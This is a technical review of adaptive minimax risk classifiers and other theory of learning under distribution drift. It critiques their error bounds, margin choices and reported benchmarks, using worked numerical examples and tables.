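Álvarez and colleagues argue that the recursion doesn't need very accurate values of σ² and d. Their theorem supports this only for overestimates, since its guarantee remains valid when the values are too large but deteriorates when they are too small. But when drift is slow, overestimating d loses most of the benefit of older batches.

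### Revising earlier estimates

Later batches also contain information about earlier ones. A backward pass starts from the newest estimate and works towards the oldest, replacing each forward estimate with a weighted average:

revised τ̂_j = revised τ̂_{j+1} + (d / (s_j + d)) × (τ̂_j − revised τ̂_{j+1}).

If d is small compared with s_j, the averages have hardly moved, and the revised estimate for batch j is close to the one for batch j + 1. If d is large, batch j keeps its own forward estimate. (The 2025 paper has the right formula, but its verbal description reverses these two cases.)

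In the worked example, a batch in the middle of a long sequence has 2,002 effective samples, 1,051 from itself and earlier batches and 951 from later ones. To limit computation, the experiments revise only the last three batches at each step, and the 2025 paper states that this achieves the benefit of later batches in most situations. But when drift is as slow as in the example, three later batches add only 287 effective samples, less than a third of the 951 available.

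The backward pass helps when a system must still classify cases from earlier periods, as in continual learning. It doesn't change the estimate for the newest batch, so it can't improve a classifier that only handles current cases.

### The effective-sample-size theorem

For a single fixed distribution, the reported bound exceeds R∞, its value with exact averages, by an amount that shrinks as 1/√n. The batch papers prove that the same holds under drift with the effective sample size in place of n. In the 2025 version, with probability at least 1 − δ,

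R(U_j) ≤ R∞_j + M ( κ √(2 log(2m/δ)) + λ₀ ) × (sum of the absolute components of μ∞_j) / √N_j.

Here M is the largest absolute value a feature can take, m is the number of components, and λ₀ is the width of the margins in standard errors. The constant κ is 1 or less if the changes and the noise are no more spread out than normal distributions with the stated variances. It is larger if the stated variances are too small or if extreme changes are more common than under a normal distribution.

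The proof follows the error through the recursion. After each update,

new error = (1 − η) (old error + change) − η × (sampling noise).

The three sources of error are independent. If none of them has heavier tails than a normal distribution of the right scale, neither does the new error, and its scale is at most κ√s_j. The logarithm comes from applying a standard tail inequality to all m components at once.

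The theorem uses the largest d of any component to calculate N_j. One fast-moving feature therefore lowers the guarantee for the whole classifier, even though the filters adapt to each feature separately.

A second theorem replaces the recursion with simple formulas that depend on the product nd. For a feature with variance 1, nd is the squared change between batches divided by the sampling variance of one batch average. The table shows the results after 20 batches of 100 samples each.

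| Drift | Condition | Guaranteed N_j | d in the example | Guarantee | Recursion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very slow | nd < 1/j² | n (1 + (j − 1)/3) | 0.000001 | 733 | 1,976 |
| Moderate | 1/j² ≤ nd < 1 | n (1 + 1/(5√(nd))) | 0.0001 | 300 | 1,011 |
| Fast | nd ≥ 1 | n (1 + 1/(3nd)) | 0.01 | 133 | 162 |

With very slow drift, every old batch keeps contributing, and N_j grows in proportion to the number of batches. With moderate drift N_j levels off, and with fast drift old batches add very little. The formulas reproduce this pattern but substantially understate the benefit of old batches. They can even decrease when they should increase. For d = 0.0001, the guarantee falls from 367 after nine batches to 300 after ten, while the recursion rises from 742 to 791.

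The papers state these formulas for features whose variance or size is at most 1. But the same d is a larger relative change for a feature that varies less, and the proof works only if the features are on a scale of 1. For features on a smaller scale, d should first be divided by the variance.

### How wide the margins need to be

The theorem limits how far the reported bound can rise above R∞. Whether the true error stays below that bound is a separate question that depends on λ. The 2023 version sets each margin to one standard error, √s_j. The 2025 version uses 0.7 standard errors, a value that Álvarez and colleagues chose from results on simulated data and kept for all their experiments.

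If an estimate's error is normally distributed, a margin of one standard error covers it 68% of the time, and a margin of 0.7 covers it 52% of the time. Covering every component at once is much harder. With ten independent components, one standard error succeeds about 2% of the time, and with 800 it practically never does. For 800 components and 95% confidence, the factor in the theorem is

√(2 log(2 × 800/0.05)) ≈ 4.6

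standard errors when κ is 1. Exactly normal errors would need about 4.0.

Suppose both components of the two-point example have the standard error of 0.032 from the worked case, the true error is 20%, and the estimates are exact. Margins of 0.7 standard errors give a reported bound of 22.3%, and margins of one standard error give 23.2%. Covering both components with 95% confidence requires margins of 3.0 standard errors, which raise the bound to 29.6%. The margins for 800 components would raise it to 34.8%.

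Narrow margins can still work reasonably well, because spare margin in some components can offset shortfalls in others. The average absolute value of a normal error is 0.8 standard errors, so with margins of that width the shortfalls and the spare margin would cancel on average if the weights were unrelated to the errors. But training gives more weight to features whose estimated averages make them look useful, and some look useful only because of estimation error. The shortfalls and spare margin therefore cancel less completely than this calculation suggests, and the bound has no stated level of confidence.

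### A discrepancy in the 2022 formula

The AMRC of 2022 calculates λ differently, because each component of τ̂ is the product of an estimated prior p̂ and an estimated class average γ̂. If the two estimates are independent and have variances v and P, the variance of their product is approximately

λ² = vP + p̂²P + γ̂²v.

The paper's formula has this form, with v = p̂(1 − p̂). That is the variance of a single label, but p̂ is an average over 200 labels, so v should be 200 times smaller if the labels are independent.

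The difference is large in the two-point example, where p̂ is ½ and γ̂ is 0.6. Even if the class averages are known perfectly, so that P is zero, the printed formula gives a margin of λ = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. This raises the reported bound to 50%, and the best rule is then to toss a coin. Dividing the label variance by 200 gives λ = 0.021 and a bound of about 22%. More generally, for any class with a prior of ½ or less, the printed margin is at least as large as the estimate it surrounds.

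Alvarez's code stores the running share of each class after every case and sets v to the variance of the last 200 stored shares. This variance has roughly the right scale, which may explain why the bounds plotted in the 2022 paper are informative. But consecutive shares come from almost the same labels, so they differ less than independent estimates would. For independent labels and a stable prior, their variance is on average a third of the correct v. With this v, the margin in the example shrinks to 0.012 and the bound to 21.2%.

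The code also has an indexing error. A case from one class updates that class's features and the first feature of the next class, which it pulls towards zero. This hardly matters with 400 features per class, but with only one it would spoil the next class's only average.

### Do averages move like a random walk?

The theory of the batch method assumes that changes between consecutive batches are independent and have mean zero. The changing quantity therefore follows a random walk, and its typical distance from the starting point grows with time. Much of the earlier theory of learning from several tasks instead assumes that each batch's distribution is drawn independently, so neighbouring batches are no more alike than distant ones.

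Álvarez and colleagues tested the two assumptions on Airlines and on UTKFaces, a collection of face photographs grouped by age. They computed partial autocorrelations of the batch averages, which at lag 1 measure how strongly a batch average is related to the previous one. At lag 2 they measure how strongly it is related to the average two batches back, after removing what the one in between explains. Independent batches would have values near zero at every lag. On both data sets the value at lag 1 was clearly above zero.

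This is good evidence against independent batches, but weaker evidence for a random walk. An average that moved halfway back to a fixed level after each batch would also have a clearly positive autocorrelation at lag 1, of about 0.5. For a random walk measured with little noise, the autocorrelation would be close to 1.

Airlines also had positive partial autocorrelations at lag 2, which the paper takes as a reason to consider higher-order filters. Sampling noise could also explain them. When each batch average is noisy, the last two together predict the next one better than the last one alone, which makes the lag-2 value positive even if the true average has no velocity. When there is little noise, persistent velocity makes the lag-2 value negative, because the best forecast continues the latest movement and so subtracts part of the older average.

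Mathematically, such changes also cannot continue forever, because probabilities and averages of bounded features must stay within fixed limits. If a feature lies between −1 and 1, the variance of its average across all possible histories is at most 1. The variances of uncorrelated changes add up, so changes with d = 0.0001 can continue for at most 10,000 batches. Independent changes must stop sooner, because even an improbable run in one direction must stay within the limits. Independent steps of +0.01 or −0.01 starting from zero could reach the limit after 100 batches, and no other independent changes with the same variance could last longer. Eventually the changes must shrink or start to depend on the current average.

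This is less serious for the filter itself than it sounds. With a gain of 9.5%, a batch 50 steps old has less than 1% of its original weight, so the random-walk assumption only has to be a fair approximation over a few dozen batches. An average well away from its limits can behave like a random walk for that long.

Changes with a consistent direction cause larger errors. Suppose the components of the two-point example shrink by 0.01 in every batch. The squared change is still 0.0001, so the filter's d is correct, but the mean of the changes is no longer zero. An order 0 filter's estimate settles 0.01/0.095 = 0.105 from the true value, more than three times its stated standard error. With margins of 0.7 standard errors, the reported bound is about 8 percentage points below the true error. An order 1 filter would remove this lag if the trend lasted long enough. Daily and seasonal cycles, such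 as those in electricity demand, also break the assumption because their changes are partly predictable.

### After an abrupt change

A sudden jump is the hardest case for a filter designed for small steps. Suppose the class averages in the two-point example move from +0.6 and −0.6 to +0.2 and −0.2 between two batches. The same rule is still the best available, but its error rises from 20% to 40%. The components of τ are now 0.1 and −0.1, while the filter's estimates are still 0.3 and −0.3.

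The table compares a filter that uses the correct d for normal times with one that uses the inflated estimate from neighbouring batches. Both have margins of 0.7 standard errors, and the calculation leaves out sampling error.

| | d = 0.0001 | d = 0.0201 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | 9.5% | 73% |
| Margin for the next batch | 0.023 | 0.116 |
| Reported bound before the jump (true error 20%) | 22.3% | 31.6% |
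| Reported bound just after the jump (true error 40%) | 22.3% | 31.6% |
| Batches after the jump with a bound below the true error | 22 | 1 |

The accurate filter is much better until the jump and much worse afterwards. It closes only a tenth of the remaining gap with each batch, and its margins do not widen, because the recursion for s_j does not respond to unexpected data. Its bound is too low for 2,200 cases. The noisy estimate of d makes the filter forget quickly, which wastes most of the old data in quiet periods but helps it recover after a jump. In the actual batch method, the jump would also briefly increase the estimated d, because the calculation includes the difference between the batches on either side of the jump.

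The theorem on effective sample size still applies to data with occasional jumps, but only with a large κ. For features between −1 and 1 and a typical change of 0.01, the general limit on κ in the batch papers is 200. The resulting bound exceeds 100% for any realistic amount of data.

The AMRC code re-estimates q and r after every case to adapt to change, with a weight of 0.7 on the newest evidence, but this doesn't necessarily make it respond faster. For example, the filter from the start of this section has P = 0.02, r = 0.64 and a gain of 3%. If a case falls 1.6 below its estimate, the code multiplies the squared difference by the squared gain before adding it to q, so P rises only from 0.020 to 0.021. The same difference enters the estimate of r almost in full and raises it from 0.64 to 1.89. The next gain therefore falls from 3% to 1.1%, and further differences of the same size keep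 it near 1%. Because the code treats most of the jump as extra noise, it follows the new average more slowly than a filter with fixed variances would.

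## Other theorems about learning under drift and the limits they set

An adaptive MRC computes its margins from a model in which averages drift like a random walk. Older theorems make a cruder assumption, that the distribution can move only a limited distance per step, and give the best accuracy any method can reach under that limit.

### Old data against fresh data

Suppose a method looks at the last W cases and picks, from a fixed family of rules, the one with the fewest mistakes on them. The choice of W involves the same trade-off as the window for the class priors. The statistical error, which comes from chance in the mistake counts, shrinks as √(ν/W), where ν is the VC dimension, the measure of the family's richness (many papers write d instead). The drift error grows with W: when the distribution moves by at most Δ per case, a case W steps old comes from a distribution up to WΔ away.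 Apart from constants, the excess error is then at most

√(ν/W) + WΔ.

Setting the derivative to zero gives W = (ν/4Δ²)^(1/3), and the minimum is about 1.9 (νΔ)^(1/3). Philip Long proved this cube-root rate in the 1990s.

The two-point example has four deterministic rules: follow the sign of x, do the reverse, always give one class, or always give the other. Their VC dimension is 2. With Δ = 0.0001, the trade-off looks like this.

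| Window W | Statistical error | Drift error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20.0% | 0.5% | 20.5% |
| 100 | 14.1% | 1.0% | 15.1% |
| 368 (the best) | 7.4% | 3.7% | 11.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.5% | 10.0% | 14.5% |
| 5,000 | 2.0% | 50.0% | 52.0% |

A longer record doesn't help here, because the best window stays at 368 cases however many the user has stored.

The early theorems measured Δ by total variation distance or by its double, the L1 distance. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012), in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, object that this distance can be large when nothing relevant has changed. If every case in the two-point example carried its date, the distributions of two different days would not overlap at all, and their total variation distance would be 1 even if the classes looked the same as before. They use the discrepancy instead, which is the largest change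 in the error of any rule in the family:

disc(p, q) = max over h of |ℓ(h, p) − ℓ(h, q)|.

When the class averages shrink from ±0.6 to ±0.4, the sign rule's error rises from 20% to 30%, the reverse rule's error falls from 80% to 70%, and the constant rules' error stays at 50%. The discrepancy is 0.1, and adding a date that no rule uses doesn't change it.

With probability at least 1 − δ, their theorem gives, for every rule in the family at once,

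R(h) ≤ mistake rate on the window + 2 × complexity + average discrepancy + √(log(1/δ)/2W).

The complexity term measures how well the family can fit random labels. The average discrepancy is the mean distance from each distribution in the window to the current one. A user can compute or bound everything on the right-hand side except the average discrepancy.

Mohri and Muñoz Medina also define a label-free discrepancy, which is the largest change in how often two rules in the family disagree. A user can estimate it from unlabelled cases, but it detects only changes in the features. In the simplified electricity market, high demand remained at 60% of half-hours when demand stopped carrying information about the price, so the label-free discrepancy was zero even though the old rule's error rose from 28% to 52%.

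### The best possible rates

Without further assumptions, no method can improve on the cube-root rate, (νΔ)^(1/3), by more than a constant factor. The rate is better if some rule in the family labels every case correctly, because a few mistakes are then enough to eliminate a bad rule, and the statistical error shrinks as ν/W. Minimising ν/W + WΔ gives a window of W = √(ν/Δ) and an excess error of 2(νΔ)^(1/2). With ν = 2 and Δ = 0.0001, (νΔ)^(1/3) is 5.8% and (νΔ)^(1/2) is 1.4%.

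Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, show that the square-root rate still holds under some label noise. In their model, a rule in the family gives the correct label, which is then flipped at random with a probability that may vary from case to case but never exceeds a limit η below ½. The best excess error is of order (νΔ/(1 − 2η))^(1/2), apart from logarithmic factors. The two-point example fits this model, since the sign rule is right except for flips with probability 20%. So label noise forces the cube-root rate when it is unrestricted, meaning that errors can follow any pattern.

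These rates ignore computing time. The methods that reach them search for the rule with the fewest mistakes, which can take exponential time even for halfspaces (rules that split the feature space with a flat boundary). Ma and colleagues give a polynomial-time method for problems where every case lies at least a margin γ from the boundary. Its error is at most η plus a term of order Δ^(1/3)/γ, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also show that, if a widely used conjecture about low-degree polynomial tests is true, no polynomial-time method can have an excess error below the order of Δ^(1/3) on all such problems, even when every label has the same chance of flipping. Requiring a fast method would then increase the error, but only when the distribution drifts.

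The method needs η, γ and Δ as inputs, and its guarantee gives only how the error scales. With Δ = 0.0001, it trains on blocks of 8,550 cases, during which the distribution could move by 0.855 in total variation. The first term of the guarantee is η, the limit on the noise, although the best rule's error can be much lower if few labels are that noisy.

### Choosing the window from the data

A user rarely knows Δ. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, solved the open problem of choosing W without it. Their method starts with the latest case and repeatedly doubles the window. At each step it estimates every rule's error from the last W cases and from the last 2W. If no rule's two estimates differ by more than a threshold proportional to 1/√W (apart from a tiny logarithmic factor), their analysis shows that the longer window is at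 least as good, and the doubling continues. A larger difference means that the distribution has moved, and the method stops at W.

A learner can find the rule whose error rate differs most between the older and newer halves of the 2W cases without checking the rules one by one. It flips the labels of the newer half and picks the rule with the fewest mistakes on the altered data, because that rule does well on the old cases and badly on the new ones with their original labels.

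The resulting excess error is within a constant factor of the best trade-off any window could offer. Without drift, the window very probably grows to more than half of the data, and the excess error shrinks almost as fast as in ordinary learning from a fixed distribution. The method can also do far better than one that relies on Δ. Mazzetto and Upfal construct a sequence in which two small regions alternate in having the wrong labels, so the distribution moves by Δ at every step but always stays within Δ of the current distribution. With Δ = 0.001, a method built for the per-step limit can guarantee an excess error of order Δ^(1/3), or 10%, while theirs approaches the order of Δ, or 0.1%, as the amount of data grows.

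The theorem's constants are large enough to make the method slow to detect a sudden change. For the four rules of the two-point example and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality makes the threshold about 18/√W. Suppose the two classes swap, so that the sign rule goes from 20% error to 80%. The longer window contains the shorter one, so the two estimates can differ by at most 30 percentage points, and the test cannot detect the swap until about 3,500 cases later. With 100,000 cases on record and a swap 3,000 cases ago, the method trains on the last 65,536 cases and chooses the old rule, which is now wrong 80% of the time. This doesn't contradict the theorem, whose guarantee is above 100% for any window shorter than about 8,800 cases. With a lower threshold, the method would react sooner, but the proof would no longer cover it.

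Baby, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift*, reach a similar guarantee with wavelets, a standard tool for removing noise from signals. The simplest kind, the Haar wavelet, describes a sequence by the differences between the averages of neighbouring blocks, at every block length from one case upwards. The method sets small differences to zero, shrinks the others, and rebuilds the latest value. When there is little drift, few differences are large, so the method averages over long stretches without choosing a window. For classification it needs one training run, whereas the number of runs the doubling method needs grows with the logarithm of the record's length.

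Other wavelets can also represent steady trends with few terms, much as a higher-order Kalman filter does. Baby and colleagues found smaller errors with them in simulations, but have not proved that wavelets in general do at least as well as Haar. The constants are again large. With 1,024 observations and δ = 0.05, the Haar guarantee is about 140 times the error of the best trade-off.

Neither method gives the user a bound on the current error, because the drift error remains in the guarantee as an unknown. In *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions*, Mazzetto (2024) estimates the statistical error from the data, which helps when a distribution has a thousand possible values but four of them account for nearly all cases. The drift error cannot be estimated, because each distribution supplies only one case. With a batch of cases from each distribution, a user could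 estimate how far the past distributions were from one another, but no past data could reveal a change that happened just before the next case.

Mazzetto and Upfal also proved a lower bound. Let Δ_W be any limit, growing with W, on how far the last W distributions can be from the current one. Whatever method is used, there is a sequence within that limit for which, with probability at least 1/8, the excess error is at least a constant times

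min over W of ( √(ν/W) + Δ_W ).

The proof uses an idea from Mazzetto and Upfal's work on density estimation. The distribution stays fixed until W cases ago, then drifts slowly in one of many directions, with W just small enough that the direction cannot be determined from the data. They also showed there that, when the drift per step is limited, the cube-root bound holds on average over a long record, so moments of high error are not rare.

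The lower bound depends on how fast Δ_W, the distance after W steps, grows. If it is at most ΔW^a, then for a fixed family the best excess error is of order Δ^(1/(2a+1)). Steady movement in one direction has a = 1, which gives the cube root of Δ. In a random walk many steps cancel, so the typical distance grows only as √W, and a = ½ gives √Δ. The filter of an adaptive MRC also has a standard error of roughly √Δ when there is one case per step and the typical step is Δ. Its faster rate therefore comes from the random-walk assumption and disappears if the averages keep moving in the same direction.

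### When the best rule does not move

A distribution can change a great deal without changing which rule is best. *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization* (Brock and Nagler, 2026) accounts for this in its analysis of methods that give each past case a weight. It splits the excess error into a learning error, which depends on the effective sample size of the weights, and a drift error, which compares the best possible predictor for the weighted past with the best possible predictor for the present. The bound on the learning error holds for all weights in a chosen class at once, so it remains valid when a user uses the data to pick the weights. It also allows dependence between cases, provided that the dependence fades with time.

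In *Beyond Discrepancy* (Brock and Nagler, 2026), they restrict the comparison to the family of predictors in use and call the result the oracle drift:

oracle drift = current error of the rule that was best for the weighted past − current error of the rule that is best now.

The oracle drift is never more than twice the discrepancy, but it can be much smaller. The clearest case is a linear regression in which only the noise changes. The relationship between features and outcome stays constant, so the best predictor does too, and the oracle drift is zero. But more noise adds the same amount to every predictor's squared error, and the discrepancy counts that as drift. In the paper's simulation, the noise variance rises from 0.12 to 2.72 over 200 steps. With equal weights on all earlier cases, the discrepancy at the end is about 1.74. A user who relied on the discrepancy would discard old data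 that is still useful.

Comparing only predictors that do well on past data doesn't help, since the noise raises their errors equally. Measuring each error relative to the best predictor's would remove the effect of the noise, but not the effect of a change in the features, which can alter the size of a wrong predictor's error without changing which predictor is right.

Even when the best predictor does move, the discrepancy can overstate the damage. Suppose we predict a quantity with a single number between −1 and 1, and the quantity's mean moves from 0 to 0.1 while its variance stays the same. Continuing to predict 0 adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the expected squared error. The discrepancy is 0.21, because the expected squared error of the poor prediction −1 rises by that much. In general, when the mean in such problems moves by a small amount, the oracle drift grows with the square of that amount,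 while the discrepancy grows in proportion to it.

The quadratic result is for squared error. With the 0-1 loss and finitely many feature values, the oracle drift is zero until a different rule becomes best, then grows linearly. In the two-point example, when the averages shrink to ±0.4, the oracle drift is zero and the discrepancy is 0.1, which is exactly how much the sign rule's error rises. The discrepancy overstates the excess error, but an estimate of the error itself has to include the extra noise. The two corrections in the AMRC theorem differ in the same way, since β is zero when the best weights don't change, while α is not.

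The oracle drift can't be computed from past data either, because it depends on the best rule for the current distribution.

### Total mistakes against a moving comparator

Online learning theory does not assume that the data come from a distribution. Its guarantees hold for every sequence of cases and labels. They bound the dynamic regret, which is a method's total loss minus that of a comparator, a sequence of rules that may change over time.

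For a linear rule, a simple method is to move the weights a small step of size η against the gradient of the latest loss. Let the weights and the features both have length at most 1, and let P be the total distance that the comparator's weights travel, known as its path length. For a convex loss such as the hinge loss, a few lines of algebra give

dynamic regret ≤ (2 + 2P)/η + ηT/2.

Small steps make the first term large because the rule falls behind a moving comparator, while large steps make the second term large because the rule responds too strongly to noise. The best step size gives 2√(T(1 + P)). Over the 45,312 half-hours of the electricity record, that is 426 for a comparator that never moves, 1,412 for a path length of 10 and 4,279 for a path length of 100. The best step size depends on P, but Álvarez and colleagues note that some methods work without knowing P by combining rules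 trained with different step sizes.

These guarantees survive the long runs of rises and falls in electricity prices, which invalidate the martingale argument behind the MRC bound on total mistakes. They can still be loose. The hinge loss is at least 1 for every mistake, so the total loss is an upper bound on the number of mistakes. In the two-point example, the best comparator has a hinge loss of 0 on correct answers and 2 on wrong ones. With an error of 20%, the bound on mistakes is therefore 40% of cases plus the regret. (The doubled MRC bound for a deterministic rule is also 40% there, before any margins.)

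During learning, nobody knows how well the best comparator will do or how much it will change. After the last label arrives, a user can compute the bound exactly for any comparator, but counting the learner's mistakes is easier.

### Wasserstein uncertainty sets

Other minimax methods also start from an uncertainty set, but theirs contains every distribution within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the observed sample. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one into the other.

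Le, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, study the worst-case error of a given rule over such a set. The worst case moves correctly classified cases to the nearest point where the rule would get them wrong, starting with those that have the least distance to move, until it uses up the movement the radius allows. In the two-point example with a boundary at zero, every correct case is at distance 1, so a radius of 0.05 allows 5% of cases to cross. The worst-case error is then 25%, the same as for an MRC with margins of 0.05.

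These distances are easy to calculate for a linear rule but hard for a neural network. Searching for nearby misclassified points gives only a lower limit on the worst-case error, and a guarantee needs an upper limit. Many methods therefore replace the 0-1 loss with a smoother one such as cross-entropy. Le and colleagues proved that a rule whose worst-case error is nearly 100% can then score better than one whose worst-case error is zero. MRCs avoid this problem because they use the 0-1 loss directly.

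Álvarez and colleagues argue that such sets would need "possibly complex tracking" when the distribution moves, but they don't demonstrate this. One simple approach is to enlarge the set's radius to allow for drift. If each step moves the distribution by at most ρ in Wasserstein distance, the radius for a window of W cases needs to cover the sampling error plus about ρW/2.

The difficulty is that the sampling error shrinks much more slowly than an MRC's when there are many features. With ten features, halving it takes 1,024 times as many cases, and under drift most of those would be too old to use. An MRC tracks only a list of averages, each with its own margin, so it can discard old data sooner for the averages that change quickly, which a single radius does not allow. Le and colleagues also forbid any movement between labels, so their set excludes every change in the class priors. Sets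 can also be based on f-divergences, another measure of distance, but with common choices such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a set centred on the sample excludes any distribution that produces a case not yet seen.

### Is the MRC bound the only computable one?

In 2022 Álvarez and colleagues wrote that existing techniques offer "qualitative bounds but not computable tight performance guarantees". By 2025 they had narrowed this claim, acknowledging computable guarantees for tasks that don't evolve but saying that those for evolving tasks depend on discrepancies that nobody can compute in practice.

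A fair test gives both kinds of bound the same information. Suppose the user of the two-point classifier knows that the distribution moves by at most 0.0001 per case in total variation. The sign rule makes 20% mistakes on the last W cases, and δ is 0.05. Since there are only four rules, Hoeffding's inequality can replace the complexity term, and the discrepancy bound is

20% + √(log(80)/2W) + 0.0001 (W + 1)/2.

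The MRC uses the same knowledge to set λ. Each margin must cover the sampling error and the drift of one average. Because x ranges from −1 to 1, both allowances are twice as large as in the formula above.

| Window W | Discrepancy bound | MRC bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35.3% | 50.0% |
| 500 | 29.1% | 38.2% |
| 1,000 | 29.7% | 39.4% |
| 2,000 | 33.3% | 46.6% |

Both bounds are computable, and the discrepancy bound is lower in every row. The MRC bound is tight for its own uncertainty set, but that set lets both averages move by the full amount at once, which the limit on total variation rules out. Adding a third feature to Φ, equal to x in class 1 and −x in class 2, would lower the MRC bound for 1,000 cases to 29.9%. The difference therefore comes from the choice of features, not from a flaw in the minimax method.

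Neither figure would be a guarantee without the limit of 0.0001. The MRC bound looks more computable only because λ already includes an assumption about drift, while the older theorems leave the drift in the formula as an unknown. Users of an adaptive MRC don't have to supply a limit, but they must assume that the next change will resemble past ones. If the data come in batches, users of the older theorems could estimate past discrepancies and make the same assumption.

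The better argument for MRCs is computational. The discrepancy bound was easy to use here because there were only four rules to check. With many features and unrestricted label noise, finding the linear rule with the fewest mistakes is believed to be intractable, and computing a discrepancy from labelled data means solving the same kind of problem. Training an MRC means solving a convex problem, which gives both the rule and its bound.

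## Tests on simulated and recorded data streams

An adaptive MRC computes a bound on its error probability at every step. Researchers cannot check this bound directly on recorded data, because both the rule and the distribution may have changed by the next case. In a simulation they choose the distribution, so they can calculate the true error probability at each step. They therefore use simulations to test the bound and recorded data mainly to measure accuracy.

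### Two classes on a circle

In 2022, Álvarez and colleagues simulated two equally common classes with two features. The class averages sit on opposite sides of a circle of radius 4, and individual cases scatter around them with a variance of 2 in each feature. Each average moves back and forth along its own half of the circle, at up to 9 degrees per step, so the classes swap positions about every 31 steps.

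The classes never get closer together, so the best possible rule always has an error of about 0.2%. The difficulty is keeping up with the drift, because a rule that was ideal 31 steps ago can now misclassify 99.8% of cases, and only about 16 new cases per class have arrived since then.

Álvarez and colleagues ran the simulation 10,000 times and plotted the average reported bound and true error at each step, with the correction α set to zero. They conclude that the order 1 filter "can offer tight upper bounds" on the error, but claim only accurate estimates for orders 0 and 2.

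The average error over many runs can be below the bound even when the bound fails in some of them. For example, if the bound is 25% in every run and the error is 20% in half of the runs and 28% in the other half, the average error is 24%, but the bound fails in half of the runs. The paper doesn't report how often the bound held in individual runs.

A tight bound is also easier to achieve in this simulation because it uses the two features without transforming them. The randomised rule's probabilities are therefore linear in the features, and its error depends on the distribution almost entirely through the class averages. If the most extreme recorded case lies 8 units from the centre and the averages are known exactly, the bound and the randomised rule's error are both 25%, while the deterministic rule with the same weights has an error of 0.2%. Agreement between the bound and the error shows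 that the filter tracked the averages well, but the bound can still be far above the error that the features allow.

The 25% bound also depends on ignoring cases that have not appeared yet. Normally distributed features have no largest value, so if the uncertainty set allowed every possible case, any nonzero weights would make φ(μ) infinite, and the bound would be 50%.

On the circle, the higher-order filters made fewer mistakes overall despite their worse start. At top speed, a class average moves about 1.3 units between consecutive cases of that class, so an order 0 filter with a gain of 50% would trail it by roughly 2.5 units. A filter that also estimates velocity can remove much of this lag until the direction reverses.

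### A rotating boundary

In the simpler 2025 simulation, a straight line through the origin separates two classes without label noise and turns by 5 degrees between batches. If the cases are spread evenly in all directions, a rule that was perfect for one batch has an error of 2.8% on the next. The classifier gets 10 labelled cases from each batch. Álvarez and colleagues again averaged over 10,000 runs and found that the reported bound could be a tight upper bound on the error, both with past batches alone and with later batches included. They describe the bound as an accurate estimate when each batch has 100 labelled cases. They also plotted the corrected bound, which needs the true mean vector.

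Both simulations are difficult for the method in one respect, because the averages keep moving in the same direction for many steps instead of following a random walk. The inflated estimate of drift speed probably helps with this. With 10 cases per batch, the gain is typically 73% or more, and the filter trails the rotation by only about 7 degrees.

However, Álvarez and colleagues showed that the bounds were tight on the same kind of simulated data that they had used to choose the margin width of 0.7 standard errors, which weakens the evidence. A different simulation, with the width already fixed, would have been a fairer test. As in 2022, the paper reports averages but not how often the bound held.

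Another 2025 simulation tested whether tracking each component separately helps. The boundary had five coefficients, which changed either independently or all together. Álvarez and colleagues report that their method handled independent changes better than Condor, which reweights old models, and GEM, which stores examples from earlier batches.

### Twelve recorded streams

For their 2022 benchmark tests, Álvarez and colleagues used 12 data streams common in drift research. The tasks include predicting rain, flight delays, electricity prices and bad credit risks, and recognising poker hands. At each step the classifier predicts a label, receives the true one and updates its rule.

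The experiments compared the AMRC, using order 1 filters, with ten existing methods. Most of these are online kernel methods, which compare new cases with stored ones, exactly or approximately, and adjust a single rule in small steps. The strongest of the ten, dynamic weighted majority (DWM), keeps a group of classifiers and gives less weight to those that make mistakes. The table shows classification errors in percent. The last column gives results for a deterministic AMRC in which all components share one gain. Ranks are averages over the streams, with 1 for the lowest error.

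| Stream | Cases | Deterministic AMRC | AMRC | DWM | Shared gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 18,159 | 30.0 | 32.3 | 30.0 | 31.3 |
| Electricity (twice daily) | 1,148 | 33.9 | 35.8 | 36.3 | 40.1 |
| Airlines | 539,383 | 39.4 | 38.9 | 37.8 | 44.5 |
| German credit | 1,000 | 30.0 | 30.3 | 41.2 | 30.3 |
| Chess | 503 | 33.4 | 27.7 | 35.2 | 38.3 |
| Usenet1 | 1,500 | 32.0 | 35.7 | 36.3 | 46.3 |
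| Usenet2 | 1,500 | 29.9 | 30.9 | 28.8 | 33.3 |
| Email | 1,498 | 33.9 | 43.7 | 39.5 | 48.4 |
| Credit card | 284,806 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Smart grid | 60,000 | 34.4 | 35.8 | 36.3 | 36.2 |
| Shuttle | 100,001 | 10.6 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 70.4 |
| Poker | 829,201 | 21.9 | 21.9 | 22.0 | 39.4 |
| Average rank | | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 7.2 |

The deterministic AMRC had the lowest error, or tied for it, on nine streams, a good record against ten competing methods. Most of the margins are small, though. It beat the best competing method by more than 3 percentage points only on German credit and Shuttle. An average rank gives a lead of 0.1 points on poker hands the same weight as a lead of 7 points on German credit.

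The results also required a lot of computation. When the optimisation algorithm ran for 500 steps per case instead of 2,000, the randomised AMRC's error rose from 15.2% to 44.6% on Shuttle and from 0.17% to 2.53% on credit card payments. The full 2,000 steps took about 52 milliseconds per case, while the other methods took between 2 and 12.

### Always predicting the commoner class

A classifier that always predicts the more common class is a useful minimum standard. The 2022 comparison doesn't include one, but it is easy to add for five of these data sets, using the class counts for their standard versions. In the German credit data, 300 of the 1,000 borrowers are bad risks. In the credit card data, 492 of 284,807 payments are fraudulent.

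| Stream | Always the commoner class | Deterministic AMRC | Shared gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.3 |
| Credit card | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Weather | 31.4 | 30.0 | 31.3 |
| Smart grid | 36.2 | 34.4 | 36.2 |
| Airlines | 44.5 | 39.4 | 44.5 |

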